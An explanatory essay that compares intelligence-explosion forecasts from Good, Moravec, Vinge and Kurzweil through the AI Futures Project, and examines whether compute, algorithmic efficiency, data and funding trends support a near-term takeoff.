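# Do deep-learning scaling trends support a near-term intelligence explosion? Predictions from 2027 to after 2100 compared

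## What an intelligence explosion is and what a predicted date refers to

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI fast enough to make years of advances in months or less. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement: AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" in this sense in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use it more broadly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They focus mostly on what would follow, which is decades of scientific and technological development within years or months. This wider development could lag well behind the acceleration of AI itself, because experiments, supply chains and regulators would still take time.

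At the early end of current forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027. At the late end, the same group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2116 for when machines could fill every human occupation. The gap exists partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because the two dates refer to different events and carry different conditions. There is no agreed test for whether an explosion has begun, and Chan and colleagues leave that to future work. Forecasters therefore predict milestones, which are levels of AI capability they expect shortly before, during or after an explosion.

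### Good's argument

The idea is older than deep learning. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. (He expected the machine by 2000.)

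In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies a step that Good left unstated. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows, as long as each one uses its ability.

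This gives a sequence of machines, each better than the last, but not the size of the steps or the time between them. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first step, however long the sequence continued (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). For an explosion, the steps have to stay large or come faster and faster.

Chalmers treats the case where improvements come at ever shorter intervals as a separate idea, the "speed explosion", and quotes arithmetic that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total converges on four years, when speed would in theory become infinite. Chalmers grants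 that physics rules this out, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

Good's original argument has another gap. He compared his machine with any one person, but a frontier AI system is the work of a company with thousands of researchers and very large computers, and a machine could outdo the cleverest of them without outdoing the company. Modern versions of the argument address this by assuming that many copies of the AI work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on AI research tasks that would take a person a working day. That implies a workforce of about 20 million, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, which could easily be wrong, and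 20 million researchers would duplicate a lot of each other's work.

In the modern versions, an explosion could also start with a system that falls well short of Good's definition, because AI would only have to be good at AI research. Chan and colleagues think this may well come before the automation of most other work, since AI research is almost all digital, its success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it themselves. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model back to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

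### Three claims in one

Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion in 2028 is claiming that AI will reach a certain level by 2028, that AI at that level will take over AI research, and that progress will then speed up. Evidence for one of these claims can be very poor evidence for another. A steady trend on a benchmark helps predict when AI will reach a given score. It is little help in predicting whether a company could hand its research over to a system with that score, and even less in predicting how the pace of progress would then change.

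Better AI adds research labour, but each further discovery tends to need more labour than the last. Whether progress would speed up depends on the balance between these effects. Researchers measure it with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done would quadruple efficiency. A growth equation implies that once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds its pace at exactly 1 and slows below 1. Even with r above 1, progress might not accelerate, because experiments need computing power, data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the researchers' ability. r must also fall below 1 eventually, because computers have physical limits.

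The arguments of autumn 2026 show that these claims can be disputed separately. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts a guest post by Ramez Naam, who argues that AI can so far automate only short chunks of the research process and that diminishing returns will reduce any speed-up it brings. A better model next year could overcome the first objection without affecting the second. In the same account, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but base their doubts on signs that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

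### The measures

Most forecasts start from one of a handful of quantities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and it rises when researchers find better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year, so ten times the operations with methods three times as efficient makes thirty times the effective compute. A scaling law is a formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Researchers fit it to many training runs and use it to extrapolate from small runs to large ones, but prediction error does not directly measure how well a model can do a job.

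The time horizon is closer to ordinary work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled humans need for a range of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model achieves a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points.

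AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI in the research. It differs from a gain in engineers' productivity. If engineers work 1.7 times as fast, the company's overall progress speeds up by less than that, because much of the work involves waiting for experiments. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would matter much more.

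To turn a measure into a date, forecasters must decide what value counts as the milestone, and this is often the shakiest step. The AI Futures Project long used time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding, but admitted in August 2026 that it is unclear which horizon would mark that event, or whether any finite one would. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had earlier wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon would be needed.

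### The milestones

The table lists the AI Futures Project's milestones from lowest to highest, followed by two that AI Impacts, a research group, uses in its surveys of AI researchers.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
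| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI's lead over the company's top researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |
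| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could fully take over every occupation |

The tests for AC and SAR are weaker than they look, because a company could pass either one while still employing people. Each test depends on which of two things the company would sooner give up, and people and AI together may do better than either alone. In the project's model, a company with an AC could drop all its human coders and still move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

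SAR covers only AI research. TED-AI is much broader and is defined in the model as AI that could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. HLMI and full automation of labour can't be placed on the same scale because they include physical work. HLMI also requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers, so a system that reasons better than every expert but can't lift a patient, or costs more than a nurse, has not reached it. Survey respondents in 2023 put HLMI at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116, even though one would expect the two to arrive at about the same time, since occupations consist of tasks.

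Some people who discuss timelines are predicting something other than a capability. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists several such endpoints in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the first large effects in the physical world and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

### One forecaster, several dates

An invented forecaster, Ana, expects AI to pass the Automated Coder test at the end of 2028. She expects research judgement to take another year and a half, which puts SAR in mid-2030. She thinks AI will then speed up AI research enough to bring TED-AI in mid-2031 and superintelligence a year later. She doesn't expect robots to do physical work for less than a human wage until 2045, so that is her date for both HLMI and full automation of labour. A journalist could accurately give 2028, 2031 or 2045 as Ana's date for "human-level AI". If a colleague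 also says 2045 but means SAR, the two forecasts for SAR differ by fifteen years.

Now suppose Ana changes one assumption and decides that discoveries will get harder so quickly that handing research to AI barely speeds it up. Her timelines for AC and SAR, meaning her forecasts of when AI will reach them, stay roughly the same, but TED-AI slips to 2038 and superintelligence to some time after 2050. She now expects a slower takeoff, which is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from its date. In a real example from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's parameters give one year from AC to superintelligence, and substituting Lifland's lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste (choosing experiments and learning from them) lengthens that to 1.75 years.

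### Medians and conditions

A published date is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread around it can be very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2085. He has since moved to earlier dates, but a distribution of this shape is typical. If the event happened five years early, or hadn't happened by 2050, that would be only weak evidence against such a forecast.

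Many medians are also conditional on a stated assumption. Suppose Ana's dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. On that assumption, she gives SAR a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2030 and a 71% chance by 2035. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that delays SAR until well after 2035. Her overall chance of SAR is then 35% by mid-2030 (0.7 × 0.5) and reaches about 50% only in 2035 (0.7 × 0.71). She can honestly publish either 2030 as her median without a slowdown or 2035 as her overall median.

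Surveys often use another condition, that the event happens at all. If someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving this century, and a median date of 2060 if it does, they are giving it a 30% chance of arriving by 2060.

Chalmers used an earlier version of the condition that there is no deliberate slowdown. He qualified every step of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The AI Futures Project adopted a firm version only in August 2026, when it decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed no such slowdowns, so comparisons between its older and newer dates need some care.

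Lifland and colleagues attach the same sort of condition to their 2027 forecast for SAR, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause. If companies paused and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would not have failed. But someone would have to judge how much of the delay was deliberate, since a pause of a few months could not explain a ten-year miss.

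## Early predictions and how they turned out

In 1965, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning and memory. The century ended without such a machine. That would be a serious failure for a 95% forecast but no great surprise for a 55% one, and "more probable than not" could mean either.

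In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, he gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His event was broader than Good's, since it could come about through AI, computer networks that might "wake up", people merging closely with their machines, or biologists improving the human brain. The first three routes depended on hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on its steady progress.

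He also described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the computers of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and the intelligence explosion would never happen.

### Moravec's method

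Vinge took his projection of hardware progress from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computing prices to find the year in which a cheap machine would match that speed.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because robot vision programs do a similar job to the retina. A human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. The programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina, so the estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS.

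Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. He chose $1,000 because he thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense only if it cost less than a human. The power it bought doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. In 1998, AI programs had about 500 MIPS, 200,000 times too little for a humanlike machine, so computing power would have to double 17 to 18 times. Moravec predicted this would happen in the 2020s. Doubling every year would take until about 2016, every 18 months until 2024, and every two years until 2033.

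The brain estimate could be badly wrong without moving the date much. In a commentary on the paper, Anders Sandberg worked from the structure of the cortex instead. He assumed 100 million columns of neurons, each linked to about 1% of the others and sending 100 signals a second along each link, and got a figure 100 times Moravec's. A factor of 100 is less than seven doublings, so it delays the hardware by 7 to 13 years. Sandberg also doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. Moravec agreed that it isn't, and said the error could make his estimate too high or too low.

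Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his own forecasts had already changed considerably. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations per second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by wiring together a million of the new single-chip computers. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, still predicted human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". When no Apollo programme for AI appeared, he changed his estimate to about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected human equivalence within forty years, so by about 2028. By then he had raised his estimate for the brain to 10 trillion operations per second. The 1998 figure was ten times higher again, because he now scaled up from the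 retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. His hardware date hardly changed, since computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

The hardware forecast did well. *Mind Children* (1988) expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. No humanlike machine followed, so anyone who had read the forecast as a date for AI would have been wrong. Moravec could fairly reply that nobody was using such supercomputers for robotics, where vehicles ran on about a billion operations per second, a level he compared to a guppy. He had also raised his estimate of the computing power needed by then.

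### What the hardware leaves out

Moravec expected fast enough computers to become capable ones because, he claimed, AI had historically improved as quickly as its researchers got faster machines. He argued that budgets had kept most AI programs at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, and that the field had made little progress. In the 1990s the programs' computing power doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

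Moravec's other evidence came from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. This supports the figure only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called that plausible but gave no independent reason for it, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

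The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples came from a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had gone into fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and where faster machines gave no particular reason to expect progress.

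Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's logic, one should fire most AI researchers and spend the money on computers for the rest. Moravec answered with an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when the workstations become powerful enough. If only ten researchers were kept and each was given a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model therefore needed to include how many trials AI takes, and how the rate of successful trials depends on researchers and computers. This omission matters a lot for predicting an intelligence explosion, because the number of artificial researchers might grow much faster than the supply of computers.

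In the 1998 paper, Moravec compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048, and did not claim that ability would arrive with the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Quoting him as predicting human-level AI for the 2020s is accurate for his 1988 book but not for his later work.

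### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's speed, 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected the software to come from neuroscience. He argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially, so researchers would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could use the brain's methods to build human-level AI by the end of the decade. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

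Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call the Singularity.

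AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion times humanity and not, say, parity with it, which would put the Singularity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil's 2045 date also requires the price trend to keep accelerating. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and he allowed about 15 years for them. At roughly one doubling a year, his own figure for the pace at the time, they would take 30 years, and the Singularity would slip to the early 2060s. Kurzweil thought the pace would keep rising. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, he claims "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth".

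This arithmetic does not include self-improvement. Kurzweil did expect machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he did not calculate how fast the cycles would go. He left about sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, and repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel. Vinge roughly agreed with him on when machines would reach human level but expected a much faster takeoff, with the world changed beyond recognition within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, perhaps within a day or two.

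### Allen's complexity brake

In a 2011 essay, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the software step. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by 2045, and Allen and Greaves thought it was more likely to slow down. The closer neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance makes the remaining problem look bigger. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

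Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms, including the charges that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. The book argues that brain-scan resolution and the size of brain databases double about every year, and that working models follow soon after the data. Scan resolution and database size measure data, so Allen could accept both trends and still maintain that understanding was slowing down. AI Impacts thinks better measures of progress in neuroscience are needed to settle the matter.

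Moravec had made a better argument for Kurzweil's side in 1998. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. He concluded that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning shapes. If so, engineers might make a lot of progress by finding a good learning method, without first understanding all the variation that learning produces.

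On neuroscience, Allen has been more accurate so far, since nobody has the effective models of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s. This has mattered less than either of them supposed, because deep learning has produced today's AI without a detailed theory of the brain. Its approach is closest to building something equivalent from scratch. Allen's complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself, as the economists Garicano and Imas suspect.

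### A collection of 95 predictions

These famous cases are a handful of forecasts by people with strong views. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for AI's creation among those Singularity Institute researchers had found in a literature search. They reported that experts contradicted one another considerably, that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed, and that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away.

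The comparison with non-experts is invalid. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public version of their data does not divide people into experts and non-experts. This correction doesn't show that the experts predicted well, and their forecasts still disagree. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the forecasts differ by a century or so, so many of them must be wrong, although the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

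The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead is a separate finding, and people often take it as proof that AI is always twenty years away. If forecasters give the same interval whatever the year, their forecasts reflect little of the evidence. AI Impacts found that old and recent predictions have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, and counts this as weak evidence that new information hardly affects them. Most of the best-known dates fall outside that range, though. Good looked 35 years ahead, and Moravec, in 1988, looked 40 years ahead. Kurzweil's 2029 is within the range, since it was 24 years away when he published it.

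The set is also skewed towards people who had something exciting to announce. A survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. It suggests most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and it had not arrived by that date. Armstrong and Sotala's data appear to include the whole survey as one prediction.

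### Wrong before, so wrong now?

| Forecast | Event | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine (more likely than not) | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence in machines | About 2028 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match the last human skills | About 2048 | Open |
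| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Only one of these dates has clearly failed. Vinge's "within thirty years" ended in 2023, but the range he said he would stand by extends to 2030. Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s are harder to judge because they assumed a huge research programme that nobody funded.

The failure of past predictions can't show how far away human-level AI is. Until it exists, every prediction of it whose date has passed must be wrong, so the record would look equally bad whether it were three years away or three hundred. The record does show that confident people have been badly wrong, which is a good reason for wide error bars on any new forecast.

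Past failures count more against new forecasts that repeat the old reasoning. The 2004 supercomputer shows the risk of assuming that AI will arrive as soon as there is enough hardware. Some later models also start from the brain's computing power, but try to account for the computation needed for training. Forecasts that extend measured gains in what AI can do have different weaknesses, and Good's failed prediction is very weak evidence against them.

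If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the predictions by Moravec (in his 1988 book), Vinge and Kurzweil will all have been about right. That would be less impressive than three independent successes, because Vinge relied on Moravec's curve and Kurzweil used much the same method.

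## How far scaling has carried AI and how long it can continue

Moravec believed that AI improved about as fast as its researchers got faster machines, but he had no way of calculating how much improvement a given increase in computing power would bring. Since 2020, researchers have had scaling laws, which estimate how much a language model's prediction error falls as computing power increases.

### The scaling law

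A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss, L, measures how badly it predicts. The standard formula is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The term with N is the error due to the model being too small, and the term with D is the error due to too little data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, A, B and the exponents a and b by fitting the formula to many training runs. Increasing only N or only D soon stops helping, because the other term doesn't shrink. According to *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a company with fixed compute has to choose between a larger model and more data.

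*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, using formulas without the E term. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used the formula above and concluded that companies had been building models too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, outperformed larger ones.

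If a company always divides its compute well between model size and data, the formula simplifies to the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a fixed floor plus a term that falls as a power of compute. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error (everything above the floor) by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11% again. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute. Exponents differ between studies, and at 0.15 a hundredfold increase would be enough, but for any given exponent, each further halving takes the same multiple of compute.

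Steady progress has therefore needed exponentially growing inputs. With the exponent at 0.05, a company that wants to cut its models' reducible error by 11% every year needs 10 times its original compute after one year, 100 times after two and 1,000 times after three. If it adds only as much compute in the second year as in the first, it will have 19 times the original amount, and the error will fall by about 3% that year.

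A small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability or hardly any. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support, which is a reason for caution about extending it by another factor of a thousand.

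### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies publish little about their newest models, so the trend is less certain after early 2025.

Most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, while investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold. Together these give a little under fourfold growth a year, and higher spending accounts for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in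 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. Known plans imply slower growth after that, with a doubling every ten months. No site on Epoch's list is due to overtake Colossus 2 before October 2027, and the largest one due by January 2028 would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s.

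The supply of AI chips, which eventually limits how fast training runs can grow, is also growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing include 3, 6 and 16 to 60 times a year, largely because they measure different things.

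The estimate of 3 comes from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same loss. This comparison leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds another threefold gain each year.

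In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability across many benchmarks falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Because they measure the ability of the finished model, their figure includes gains from post-training. As a check, they also calculated the gain directly from individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. These estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they called this method "quite unreliable".

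The range of 16 to 60 is for catch-up progress, the reduction in compute that later models need to reach a level some model has already reached. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this reduction. The result depends heavily on how inefficiently the first model used compute. A commenter objected that it came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers, many people believe, used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Developers who are catching up can also train on the output of the model ahead of them.

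The lower figures are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because AI that takes over research has to improve on the best existing methods and has nobody more advanced to copy.

Genewein and colleagues combine a threefold gain in efficiency with the growth in hardware and estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include post-training and get more than thirtyfold. On a logarithmic scale, thirtyfold growth is only about 50% faster than tenfold growth.

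Even threefold gains might not continue if growth in compute slowed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years. It accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, and finds that the gain depends strongly on scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, ten years of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware did. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes. If the gains do depend on scale, some of the apparent progress in research is a by-product of more hardware and would shrink as hardware growth slowed.

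### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. It expected electric power to be the first constraint, followed by chip production. Such a run would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, they would reach that size in early 2029, or later if Grok 4 was ahead of the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the current trend would give roughly 3,000 times more training compute by 2030. Measured from Grok 4, that would be about seven times Epoch's figure.

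Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, again found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip shortage of 2025 was in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, and not in the processors themselves.

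High-quality text is also running short, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust it later this decade. D in the scaling law would then stop growing, and making models larger would not reduce the error from too little data. Models can write more text, but training them repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. A more promising method is to use extra compute to search for good answers and check them, then train the next model on those. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero became superhuman in much the same way. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage of data may slow progress without blocking it. Their case is most convincing for subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

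The financial limit may be the hardest to overcome. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so the leading companies' share has been rising. If the two companies kept up that pace, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply, and fourfold growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch concludes that compute can't keep growing at this rate unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

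The big cloud companies are also running out of their own cash to spend. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow, but the build-out then depends on lenders' confidence as well as their own.

Revenue is the best reason to think funding will continue for a while. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy.

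Epoch doesn't expect AI progress to stop in 2029 if compute growth slows. Flat spending would still add chips each year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. But the slowdown should change how forecasters spread their probabilities across years. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI passes many possible thresholds quickly. If scaling hasn't produced an Automated Coder by about 2030, the chance of it doing so in any later year is lower, unless some new method takes over.

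### Ord's case for a slowdown

Since 2024, companies have put far more compute into two other uses, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Inference means running a finished model, and more compute lets the model reason for longer before it answers. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include RL, have started to match and overtake pre-training in compute.

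The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this shift will slow AI down, because pre-training has stalled and RL is a poor substitute. His main evidence is a pair of graphs of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. RL would therefore need 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute to match the gain from inference.

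RL could still grow quickly at first because it was such a small part of the cost. Using ten times as much RL adds 9% to total training compute when RL is 1% of it, but makes the total 5.5 times larger when RL is half. The remaining way to scale is inference, which costs money every time somebody uses the model. Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He expected less slowing in 2026 because some gains were still to come and new compute was arriving, so fast progress in 2026 is not evidence against his prediction.

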